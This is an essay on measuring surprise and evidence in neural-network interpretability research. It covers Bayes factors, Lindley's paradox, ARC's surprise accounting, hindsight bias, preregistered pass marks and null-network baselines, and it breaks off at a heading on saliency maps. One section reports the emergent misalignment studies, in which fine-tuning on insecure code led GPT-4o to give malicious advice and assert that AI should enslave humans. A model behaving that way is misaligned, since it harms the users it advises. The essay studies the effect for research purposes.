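Suppose the researcher counts 137 neurons with two subjects. Her theory predicts a count between 100 and 199, with every number in that range equally likely, so 137 had a probability of 0.01. Under the diffuse rival hypothesis, the count could be anything, and 137 had a probability of 0.001. The result was improbable under both hypotheses, but it was ten times as probable under hers. That is a Bayes factor of 10, or 3.3 bits, in favour of her theory. On the statistician Harold Jeffreys's scale for Bayes factors, strong evidence begins at 10. Someone who noticed only that the result had a 1 per cent chance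 under her theory might have counted it as evidence against the theory.

Then she remembers that a colleague had processed 137 of the neurons with an older collection of photographs. If that collection is faulty, she would expect a count of exactly 137 about half the time. She would have given this a 2 per cent chance beforehand, with 90 per cent for her theory and 8 per cent for the diffuse rival. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the finding gives

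- her theory: 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.0090
- any count at all: 0.08 × 0.001 = 0.00008
- faulty collection: 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0100

The probability of her theory is now 47 per cent, and the probability that the collection is faulty is 52 per cent. If she had not considered a faulty collection, she would have been 99 per cent sure of her theory. Horwich had in mind rivals like this one, which start out unlikely but make the finding probable. A diffuse rival gives no particular finding much probability, so it can hardly ever do the same, and beating it is only a modest achievement for a theory.

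### Lindley's paradox

Diffuse rivals are so weak that data can favor a hypothesis over one of them even when an ordinary significance test would reject that hypothesis. Jeffreys discussed this in 1939, and statisticians call it Lindley's paradox, after Dennis Lindley, who wrote about it in 1957.

In a standard example, a city records the births of 49,581 boys and 48,870 girls. If boys and girls are equally likely, the probability of a split at least this uneven is about 0.024, so we would reject equal chances at the customary 5 per cent threshold. But the probability of exactly 49,581 boys is about 0.0002 under equal chances, and only about 0.00001 if the true share of boys could be anything, with every value equally likely beforehand, because each of the 98,452 possible counts is then equally probable. The same births therefore give a Bayes factor of about 19 to 1 in favour of equal chances.

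Both calculations are correct. The significance test measures how badly equal chances fit the data, without comparing them with another hypothesis. The Bayes factor compares them with one that puts nearly all its probability on shares far from the observed one, such as 10 or 80 per cent. If a demographer narrows this alternative to shares between 50 and 52 per cent, the Bayes factor instead favours the alternative by about 2.6 to 1.

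Interpretability researchers can easily end up in this situation because they have so much data. Suppose a researcher believes that a neuron ignores whether a scene is indoors or outdoors. With a million photographs, a difference of a fraction of a per cent in its activation may be highly significant, and she may conclude that she was wrong. She should first say how large a difference she would have expected if the neuron did respond to the setting. If she would have expected a large one, the tiny difference may be evidence for her original belief. The opposite mistake is to protect a favourite theory by comparing it only with an alternative so vague that the comparison will always favour the theory.

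### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

These calculations cover only the hypotheses on the researcher's list. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported just as well as the ones they held. He calls these theories unconceived alternatives, and interpretability probably has many of them. A researcher who bets that a network works in some way nobody has described yet will often be right, but she can't use that hypothesis to predict anything.

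Suppose the researcher reserves 20 per cent for explanations she hasn't thought of and scales down her other three priors to make room. To update, she needs the probability of finding 137 neurons if one of those unknown explanations is true, and she has no way to work it out. Her theory ends up at 47 per cent if that probability is 0.001, and at 6 per cent if it is 0.5. In both cases, the odds between her theory and the faulty collection are the same as before. She can therefore compare the hypotheses she has named, but she can't say with much confidence that any of them is probably true.

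Some alignment researchers conclude that researchers should write down specific models of a network even when each is likely to be wrong. If several models with different starting points lead to the same prediction, that prediction deserves more trust than any one of the models.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, has proposed a way to measure how much surprise an explanation removes. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* begins with the limits of proofs. Checking every possible input proves exactly how accurate a network is, but takes far too long for a large network. Reasoning from the network's structure is quicker, but the proof then has to allow for the worst way the parts might interact, which weakens the guarantee. It is especially hard to prove that there is no structure.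 For example, mathematicians expect that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but nobody has proved it.

ARC therefore works with heuristic explanations, which are best guesses made by assuming there is no structure except what somebody has pointed out. For example, the best guess for the fraction of π's digits that are zero is 1/10. Unlike a proof, this guess can change if somebody points out more structure. ARC observes that interpretability researchers already reason this way. When they explain a late curve detector by its connections to an early one, they assume that no "anti-early curve detector" elsewhere cancels the signal, though they haven't ruled one out.

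The quality of such an explanation is a sum of two terms, both in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on, or equivalently the free choices one had to fix to make it work. The second is the behaviour's remaining surprisal for someone who knows the explanation. A vague explanation has a small first term and a large second term, and the reverse is true of one that lists every case.

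ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its top half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates that takes eight inputs, and a similar bottom half takes the same inputs. A final gate combines the outputs of the two halves, and some of the connections have NOT gates on them. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for every input anyone tries.

With eight inputs there are 2⁸ = 256 cases. Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely in each, so each case contributes one bit and the total is 256 bits.

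The final gate is an OR gate. It could have been an AND gate, so specifying which one takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each case now contributes only log₂(1/0.75) bits, or about 0.415. The 256 cases contribute 106.25 bits, which brings the total to about 107.25.

The circuit's two halves have 15 pairs of corresponding connections. In the 8 pairs next to the inputs, exactly one connection of each pair has a NOT gate. In the other 7, either both have one or neither does. Specifying this pattern takes 15 bits. The pattern makes the halves start out as opposites, with a correlation of −1. If the AND and OR gates are random, this correlation shrinks by half at each layer, to −0.125 at the final gate. The inputs to that gate are then both FALSE less often, and the probability of TRUE rises from 0.75 to 0.78125. The remaining surprise falls by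 15.08 bits to about 91.17, slightly more than the 15 bits added, and the total is about 107.17.

The last pattern is that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This adds 7 bits to the explanation, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, the rules for negating AND and OR, the bottom half is now the negation of the top half. Since a statement or its negation is always true, the output is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

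| What one has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

A better explanation probably can't bring the total below 23 bits, because of how ARC made the circuit. The researcher chose the top half at random, copied and negated it to get the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR gate. The 23 bits match the choices that this procedure fixed. In general, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

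The first term also penalizes absorbing findings into an existing theory. Suppose a researcher keeps her theory by blaming each of 20 odd neurons on a separate accident with a probability of 1 in 16. Each accident adds only 4 bits, but together they add 80. A new hypothesis that accounts for all 20 neurons and adds 30 bits would be far better. For the same reason, a long list of facts is an acceptable explanation of a network that has memorized them, as long as nobody finds a shorter one.

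Surprise accounting resembles the principle of minimum description length, which favours the model that gives the shortest description of the data. Applied to the 256 outputs, though, that principle would favour a trivial circuit that always outputs TRUE. ARC wants to explain why the circuit at hand behaves as it does, so it can't replace that circuit with a simpler one.

### The choice of reference class

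One objection is that the number of bits depends on what else the circuit could have been. Noticing that the final gate is OR counts as 1 bit only if the alternatives are AND and OR, with equal probability. If the gate was equally likely to be any of the 16 possible functions of two TRUE-or-FALSE inputs, the same observation counts as 4 bits. The set of alternatives, with their probabilities, is called the reference class, and it is itself a prior.

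The choice of prior makes little difference to the best explanation of the circuit, but it can change the order of the others. ARC's count assumes that each connection is as likely to have a NOT gate as not. If only a quarter of connections had one, the pattern of NOT gates would take about 16 bits to specify instead of 15. The explanation that includes the pattern would then total 108.2 bits, which is worse than the explanation that includes only the final OR gate. In a neural network, where nobody knows what the alternatives were, many comparisons between explanations could be this close.

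ARC's researchers accepted the objection. They replied that the example implicitly uses a reference class in which every gate and every NOT is random, and that this choice is somewhat arbitrary, which is an obstacle to making surprise accounting precise. They want to allow explanations that use other reference classes, or several at once, and even subjective ones that don't correspond to any exact prior. They also said the core problem was unresolved.

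This is still an open problem, although ARC has made progress on related questions. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) argue that a good method of heuristic estimation should not be able to predict its own errors. If you already expect that further arguments will raise your estimate, you should raise it now. This is a reasonable demand on any calibrated researcher, but it doesn't tell her which reference class to start from. The paper also describes obstacles to building an accurate estimator for two problems.

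Since 2025, ARC has mostly set itself a more practical test, which is whether an estimate based on a network's structure can be as accurate as one from running the network on random inputs, for the same amount of computing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a circuit with 100 inputs that outputs 1 for 49 per cent of the possible input combinations, when a circuit with no special structure should do so for half of them. If the outputs for all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations were independent, a gap this large couldn't be chance. One possible explanation is that different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs and are therefore correlated. Another is that only the first ten inputs affect the output, in which case the structure to discover is that the other 90 don't matter. There are then only 1,024 independent cases, so a gap of one percentage point is less than one standard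 deviation and can be explained by chance.

### Networks with known odds

A network with random weights has an exactly known reference class, because the researcher chooses the distribution that the weights come from. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of such a network without running it on any input. They start from the distribution of the inputs and use the weights to calculate how it changes at each layer. They describe each distribution by its cumulants, which are numbers that capture its averages, its variances and covariances, and its departures from a bell curve. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was more accurate than sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

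Researchers can calculate what to expect for the average output of a random network and how far off they are likely to be. A researcher at ARC argues that if a trained network's output lies many standard deviations from such an estimate, there must be a structural reason. But an average output is a coarse quantity, and the method does not predict how many neurons will respond to curves. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also treats random networks as only the base case, and ARC expects trained networks to be much harder. In 2026 ARC opened a public contest to improve the estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

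ARC has applied surprise accounting to very small trained networks. Its *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise of an explanation of it is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network.

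The network that ARC explains in most detail has 10 parameters. It reads two numbers, has to pick the smaller one, and is wrong about once in 13,000 times. Its output depends on the difference between a multiple of the first number and a multiple of the second, with different multipliers in each of six regions of the input space. The explanation consists of checks on the weights and multipliers:

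- the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size (14 bits)
- which multiplier is larger in each of four regions (4 bits)
- that the two multipliers in each of the other two regions agree to within one part in 2¹¹ (11 bits per region, 22 in all)

The total is about 40 bits. Someone who has made these checks can calculate the error rate almost exactly, so the remaining surprise is close to zero. ARC thinks training plausibly had to do about 40 bits of optimization, since it probably had to make those last multipliers nearly equal.

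This way of counting becomes impractical in deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially and an explanation that goes through them one by one would soon need more bits than the weights contain. ARC thinks it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, though it had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. Its researchers also worked out what several neurons compute in a network with 432 parameters, but they do not understand the network as a whole and could not use what they found to estimate its accuracy well. Readers who took up the problem have since described more of the neurons, but they relied partly on observing activations, and ARC wants explanations deduced from the weights.

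In *Returning to ARC*, an essay from 2026, ARC's executive director writes that simulating billiard balls or testing a search algorithm often gives surprising results, but that somebody nearly always explains them in the end. Neural networks are the exception so far, which the director attributes to their size. The director thinks their behaviour very likely has good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding these will be practical, and about a 10 per cent chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals in time. If this is right, a researcher who can't explain a surprising finding should still assume that an explanation exists, but not expect to learn it soon.

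### What could narrow the prior

Researchers can improve on "it could be anything" without a complete theory, because the architecture alone justifies some very firm expectations. In an ordinary layer, where every neuron receives all the inputs, the numbering of the neurons is arbitrary, so the neurons with two subjects should be scattered through the list at random. If the researcher's 137 neurons were the first 137 of the 999, the surprisal would be more than 500 bits. She should then suspect her procedure, especially the older collection of photographs if those are the neurons her colleague processed.

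The training data can narrow the prior too. If cats and cars often appear together in the training photographs, a neuron that responds to both is less surprising than one that responds to teapots and bridges. The researcher can count how often each pair of subjects appears together, predict which pairs will share a neuron, and compare her prediction with the pairs she finds. She would then have a reason to replace the flat prior with one that treats some of the 499,500 pairs as more likely than others.

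Simplicity is a broader source of expectations. Experiments on small networks suggest that training tends to produce simple functions even when many more complicated ones would fit the data equally well. Theorists often measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces an object. If each extra bit halved a function's prior probability, a function that took 10 more bits to describe than another would be about a thousand times less likely a priori.

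The researcher at ARC notes that a network with any strange property has a lower Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the weights take n bits to write down and only one in 2ᵏ of all settings of the weights has the property. One can specify a network that has the property by naming the property and then giving the network's position in a list of all the settings that have it. The position takes n − k bits, so the whole description is shorter than n bits whenever naming the property takes fewer than k bits.

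This also suggests a way to pick out the relevant types of outcome, which Schlesinger left to scientists' judgement. Naming the type "sheets that show only dogs" takes a few words and saves many bits, while naming "sheets identical to this one" takes as many bits as listing the photographs, so it saves none. The answer is still somewhat arbitrary because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and with short descriptions this can matter as much as the choice of gates did in the circuit.

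Simplicity is also a weaker guide to mechanisms than to behaviour. If two networks compute the same function by different internal steps, a bias towards simple functions doesn't favour either mechanism. And a mechanism that is simple to encode in weights may take a very long description in English, so a researcher who expects training to find simple solutions can't infer that they will be simple for her to understand.

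Researchers disagree about how much they have learned from the evidence about how understandable neural networks are. Some point out that people expected a mess inside networks and kept finding order, although seldom the kind they had guessed. Others reply that results like those of Olah and colleagues are evidence only against the extreme views that networks are completely opaque or very easy to understand. On this view, people's beliefs about the large range in between come mostly from their priors or from experience in other fields, such as biology. One suggestion is to make the dispute measurable by asking how long an explanation must be to account for a given share of a network's performance. For example, could a 300-kilobyte manual that people can follow account for most of what a model with 100 billion parameters does?

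Researchers who start with different priors can disagree for a long time. If one is 90 per cent confident that networks are understandable and another is 10 per cent confident, a finding with a Bayes factor of 3 moves them to 96 and 25 per cent. A factor of 100 would move them to 99.9 and 92 per cent, but single findings in interpretability are rarely that decisive, and people also disagree about the Bayes factor. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, partly because weak tools made neurons look more incoherent than they were. Suppose a network that is tangled in this way looks tangled 90 per cent of the time. If a clean network would look tangled 5 per cent of the time, observing a tangled-looking network favours tangling by 18 to 1. If weak tools raise that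 5 per cent to 60 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.5 to 1.

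## Predictions recorded before the result

Much of the disagreement about how surprising a finding was stems from differences in what people expected beforehand, and they usually have to recall those expectations afterward. Olah and colleagues, for example, had already found order when they wrote that they had expected a mess. A few researchers have started to record expectations first, either by asking colleagues who don't know the result or by deciding in advance what would count as success.

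### Why memory is a poor record

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that we would have predicted it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it ended, and they judged that ending more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. In another study, he and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to outcomes they believed had happened.

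The bias can greatly change a measure of surprise. If the researcher with the cats and cars gave a mixed sheet a 2 per cent chance and later remembers giving it 20 per cent, the sheet's calculated surprisal falls from 5.6 bits to 2.3.

Authors also have a reason to err in the other direction, because an unexpected result gets more attention than an expected one. Someone who was mildly surprised may remember being astonished. We don't know the size of either error, so we can't assume that the two cancel out.

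### The emergent misalignment survey

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, by training it further on a small, specialised dataset. In each example, a user asked for help with a program and got code with a security hole that nobody mentioned. Afterwards the model gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to programming.

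The team had no prediction of its own to record because it came across the effect while studying whether models can describe behaviour they have been trained into. When the researchers asked the insecure-code models how well aligned they were with human values, the models rated themselves poorly, so the team checked whether the ratings were accurate.

Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who didn't know the results. They read a long list of possible experimental results that mixed the real ones with plausible alternatives, and judged how surprising each would be. Evans, whose posts appear in *On emergent misalignment*, a commentary on the paper, says respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. When several people on Twitter said they had expected the result all along, Evans could use the survey to reply that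 researchers asked beforehand had not.

One commenter, Colin Fraser, had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. He gets only a little credit in the commentary, because many different results would have fit his prediction. Fraser said he was still surprised.

Mixing the real results with alternatives kept respondents from guessing which experiment had worked, and it would have exposed anyone who finds everything surprising. But the people who chose the alternatives knew the answer, and a list of tame alternatives would make any dramatic result stand out. Evans's summary also omits the number of respondents and their scores, and he later called the exercise "a little survey" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. No one can convert a judgement like "very surprising" into bits either, because one person may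 mean a 10 per cent chance by it and another 0.1 per cent, a difference of 6.6 bits.

The survey is decent evidence that experts were surprised, but it doesn't show whether they had good reason to expect something else. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't aware of any theory or conceptual argument that predicted the effect. If there was none, the result contradicted people's intuitions about fine-tuning, and researchers had no particular theory to revise.

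### How the result became less strange

Later research suggests that someone who knew more about the model's internals would have been less surprised. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that could make the original model misaligned. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature. In the training text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and it also responded to prompts that try to get a model to play a different character. The model therefore already had a representation of a generally bad character before its training on insecure code.

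Evans offers a compatible explanation but doesn't claim it is complete. Fine-tuning changes the personality of the assistant that the model simulates. The training text contains few characters who are malicious when writing Python and kind about everything else. A character who is bad in general is more likely to begin with and explains the insecure code equally well.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the emphasis on personas and argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data. For 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, they measured how far the original model's activations lay from its average activations on the fine-tuning prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model score its answers for evil. Prompts closer to the fine-tuning data tended to get more evil answers. Across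 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

This is an impressive regularity, but the figure makes it look stronger than it is. It comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and from whichever layer gave the best correlation, although many other layers showed the pattern too. For three of the four datasets, the nearby prompts were also the more open-ended ones, which leave more room for misaligned answers. More importantly, the distances predict where misalignment will appear if fine-tuning causes any, so nobody in 2024 could have used them to predict that insecure code would cause it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations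 from before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers to particular prompts would be afterwards.

Li and colleagues also tested whether all such models acquire the same internal direction of misalignment. In one model, the directions produced by bad medical advice and risky financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Ablating the insecure-code direction in the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. Rewriting the same training content in a different format, such as turning advice into code, cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average. Such a large effect of format is hard to explain if the model simply learns to be evil.

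Other researchers reproduced the basic effect more strongly. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports small models that gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for an earlier open model. But some of the later surprises were artefacts. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately. This was mostly because responses in the two datasets differed in length, and the quick cure disappeared once the lengths matched. There may also be more than one effect to explain. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models with nearly the same overall rate of misaligned answers can be misaligned in quite different ways.

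### Planning a rhyme

The outcomes that experts judged in the emergent misalignment survey were all about behaviour, whereas Anthropic researchers studying rhyming verse began with an expectation about mechanism. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They wanted to know when the model chose "rabbit".

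Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers set out to show that a model didn't plan ahead when it wrote rhyming lines. Language models produce one token at a time, and the researchers guessed that this one improvised until the end of the line and only then looked for a rhyme. They therefore expected a circuit with two parallel paths, one making sure that the last word made sense and the other that it rhymed. Instead, they found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began.

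The researchers tested whether these features mattered by changing them. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting a planned word made the line end in that word 70 per cent of the time. The same intervention had no effect at other tokens, which suggests that the model stores its plan at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it, as one would expect of a plan.

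Anthropic published this expectation together with the result, so readers still depend on the team's memory and candour. But it is far more useful than "something quite messy", because it describes the circuit the researchers thought they would see. The result clearly contradicts that description, since a feature for the final word is active a whole line early and removing it changes the line.

The researchers expected improvisation, but someone who had thought through how the model is trained might have given planning a fair chance. Attention heads carry information forward from earlier tokens, so when the model gets the last word of a line wrong during training, the correction also changes the computations at the line break. Researchers had also already seen signs of planning in networks that play games. The surprise counts against inferring that the model thinks one word at a time because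 it writes one word at a time, but that inference was never strong.

The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the tool missed some of the features. *What's the plan?* (2026) used simpler methods on many other models and found planning circuits similar to Haiku's. The researchers could change a model's rhyme, or its answer to a question, by steering the model, which means adding a chosen direction to its activations.

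In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui reached a narrower conclusion. They trained probes on models from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, and could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in all three, more clearly in larger models. But when they used activation patching to test whether the models relied on this information, only Gemma-3-27B did. Their conclusion may be narrower because steering tests how a model responds to an artificial change in its activations, whereas patching uses only natural activations and so comes closer to testing what the model normally does. The safest prediction is that a large language model represents upcoming rhymes but may or may not use that information.

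### Pass marks set in advance

Researchers in medicine and psychology often preregister their studies by depositing a dated plan of what they will measure and how they will analyse it. This stops them from choosing the most flattering analysis after they have seen the data. McCann (2026) applied the idea in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* to a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters. The network reads a string of brackets and outputs, at each position, the type of bracket, how deeply it is nested and whether the string is valid so far.

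McCann wanted a complete description of the algorithm and set four numerical pass marks for it before the analysis. The description's outputs had to match the network's, with a divergence (a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities) below 0.0001. Its weights also had to match, apart from differences that don't affect what a network computes. Finally, it had to predict the effects of patching or ablating a component. He applied the tests to the original network and then to four others he had trained from different random starting weights.

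| Test | Pass mark | Original network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence between outputs | below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | 0.000024 to 0.000190 |
| Largest squared difference in weights | below 0.001 | 0 | 0.264 to 0.298 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured patching effects | above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured ablation effects | above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

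The original network missed the first target by a factor of 1.74. McCann reported the miss without changing the target, then traced most of the error to the nesting depth, where the network splits its probability between neighbouring values. To gauge the severity of the miss, he damaged a copy of the network so that it confused pairs of depths. The copy's divergence was nearly a thousand times the original's.

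McCann himself points out that the three near-perfect scores are much weaker evidence. He had planned to compare the network with a program written by hand, but instead he compared it with its own weights with labels attached, so the two were bound to match. He had also planned to predict the effects of interventions from gradients. This failed badly, with negative correlations in three of five networks, and he replaced it with a method whose predictions equal the ablation effects by a mathematical identity. The pass marks stayed the same, but after these changes the network could no longer fail. By Mayo's severity requirement, passing such a test is no evidence. A preregistration therefore has to fix the test procedure as well as the pass mark.

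The comparison with the other networks was a real test, and the failed predictions were useful. (The last two rows are a single test here, because McCann used the same measurement for both.) The networks behaved almost identically, but predictions from one about the components of another were poor. A correlation of 0.6 might have passed for partial success if nobody had recorded a prediction of 0.99. McCann treated it as a failure and looked for a cause, which led him to hypothesize that the networks compute the same function in rotated coordinates.

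To check this, he applied a sparse autoencoder trained on one network to the activations of another. Its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average. After he rotated the activations, with a rotation fitted on one batch of data, the reconstructions were nearly as good as on the original network, so the rotation explains most of the mismatch in activations. Individual features still agreed only partly between networks, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.74, and no rotation he tried brought the weights close to the pass mark.

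A pass mark records what McCann would accept as success, but not how likely he thought success was. If he had privately given the networks a 5 per cent chance of passing, their failure would not have surprised him. To measure surprise as well, he would have had to write down the probability of passing next to each mark.

### Whether the expectations were any good

Even when a forecaster gives probabilities, a single surprise can't show that her expectations were unreasonable. Outcomes she gives a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in twenty, and researchers are most likely to survey forecasters when they suspect they have found such an outcome. Judging her expectations requires many forecasts, including forecasts of results that turned out to be unsurprising.

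Psychologists have come closer to this than most. In 2015 a large group called the Open Science Collaboration published its attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97 per cent had reported statistically significant results, but only 36 per cent of the repetitions did. Raters also judged how surprising each original effect was, and the more surprising effects were less likely to replicate. The correlation was weak, at about −0.24, but it is what one would expect from Bayes' theorem. Suppose a study detects an effect 80 per cent of the time when it is real and 5 per cent of the time when it is not. A positive result would then raise a 50 per cent chance that the effect is real to 94 per cent, but a 9 per cent chance to only 61 per cent.

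The 9 per cent is a realistic figure. Anna Dreber and colleagues set up prediction markets on some of these repetitions. Psychologists traded contracts that paid out if a study replicated, so the price served as a forecast. From the prices, the researchers estimated that the typical hypothesis had about a 9 per cent chance of being true before the original study. The markets predicted 71 per cent of 41 outcomes correctly, compared with 58 per cent for a survey of the participants taken beforehand. The psychologists evidently knew something about which results to distrust, and the markets revealed more of that knowledge than the survey did.

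AI researchers did worse on a different task. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave 25 experts in language processing descriptions of two methods from a published paper and asked which had performed better. Five experts who knew the topic judged each of 45 pairs. Their majority answer was right 48.9 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Using the best expert on each topic, chosen in hindsight, raised accuracy to only 60 per cent.

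The sample was small and the pairs were deliberately difficult. With 45 questions, an accuracy of 48.9 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 34 to 63 per cent, so the experts may have had some skill. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it look up older papers. It got 64.4 per cent of the same pairs right and 77 per cent of a full set of 1,585. Without the fine-tuning, models of the time did no better than guessing. Past results therefore contain information that helps predict new ones, and the experts weren't making full use of it. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training models on the same kind of comparison.

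These questions had two possible answers, whereas a question about the inside of a network usually has many more. If interpretability experts forecast no better than the experts in this study, their surprise at a finding is weak evidence about the finding.

Choosing which experiments to run is a separate skill from predicting their results, and *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* tests language models on it. The test hides all but the main claim of a recent safety paper and lets each model propose up to 64 follow-up experiments. Together, seven models proposed all eight hidden experiments from one paper but only two of seven from another, a follow-up to the work on emergent misalignment. The scoring ignores the results a model expected, so a high score doesn't show that the model would have predicted the results correctly. Because the test covers only four papers, the differences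 between them may also depend heavily on how it divided each one into claims.

The researcher with the cats and cars could measure her forecasting more directly by making a prediction about each of a network's many layers. Suppose that, before opening a layer, she divides the possible counts of two-subject neurons into ten ranges and gives each a probability. If she knows nothing and spreads her probability evenly, every result will have a surprisal of 3.3 bits. If her average after twenty layers is 2 bits, she is predicting better than an even spread would, and a result of 8 bits in the next layer is worth her attention. If her average is 4 bits, her predictions are worse than an even spread.

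## Comparisons with untrained and randomized networks

A researcher who forecasts badly can still measure how often her method gives a striking result when there is nothing to find. She can replace a network's weights with random numbers, which takes seconds and removes the mechanism she is looking for, and then run her method on this null network. This lets her estimate how probable the finding is if her hypothesis is false. She needs that probability to calculate a Bayes factor, and with a diffuse prior she would otherwise have to guess it.

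### A dead salmon and a random BERT

The best-known comparison comes from neuroscience. For *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. A typical scan consists of about 130,000 small cubes, and the standard analysis tested each one separately for a change in signal while the photographs were on display. It counted a cube as active if noise alone would produce such a large change less than once in a thousand times. Across 130,000 tests, noise should produce about 130 active cubes. The analysis found a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spine. When the team corrected for the number of tests, both disappeared, even at a very lenient threshold. In 2008, about a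 quarter of comparable studies in the journal *NeuroImage* made no such correction.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) built an equivalent for neural networks. They gave the language model BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Then they tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the reviewer's opinion. Several did at the usual 5 per cent threshold, and a simple probe also predicted the opinion better than chance.

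The team deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and doesn't expect the correlations to remain significant after correction. A probe's success on a random network can be harder to dismiss. A random BERT gives the word "terrible" the same random vector every time, and the random layers above scramble that vector in a fairly consistent way. The average over a sentence therefore retains scrambled information about its words, and a probe can learn which scrambled words go with bad reviews. This information is real, but it comes from the input, and the network only passes it on.

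### A test against null networks

Méloux and colleagues propose running the whole method on B null networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

The formula treats the real network as one more member of the group. If the real network were no different from the null networks, it would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). The lowest possible p is therefore 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 null networks, and about 0.0099 with 100. In bits, the maximum is 4.4 or 6.7, however far ahead the real network is, so it is worth also reporting that distance in standard deviations of the null scores.

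The team tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 null networks for each. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks, although the gap widened in later layers. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks.

The third task repeats a well-known finding that a probe can read a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations as the model processes the place's name. Some took this as a sign that language models contain a map of the world. The null networks here kept the model's learned embeddings, the vectors that first encode each token, and had random layers on top. A probe on the embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in coordinates, which is some 100 standard deviations better than guessing.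 After the random layers it still accounted for 38 per cent. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the end of the network they were about 25 standard deviations ahead of the random ones. The finding therefore holds up against this comparison, but a theory of what the layers compute has to explain less of it, because much of the geographic information was in the embeddings before any layer had combined one word with another.

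### Saliency maps that ignored the network

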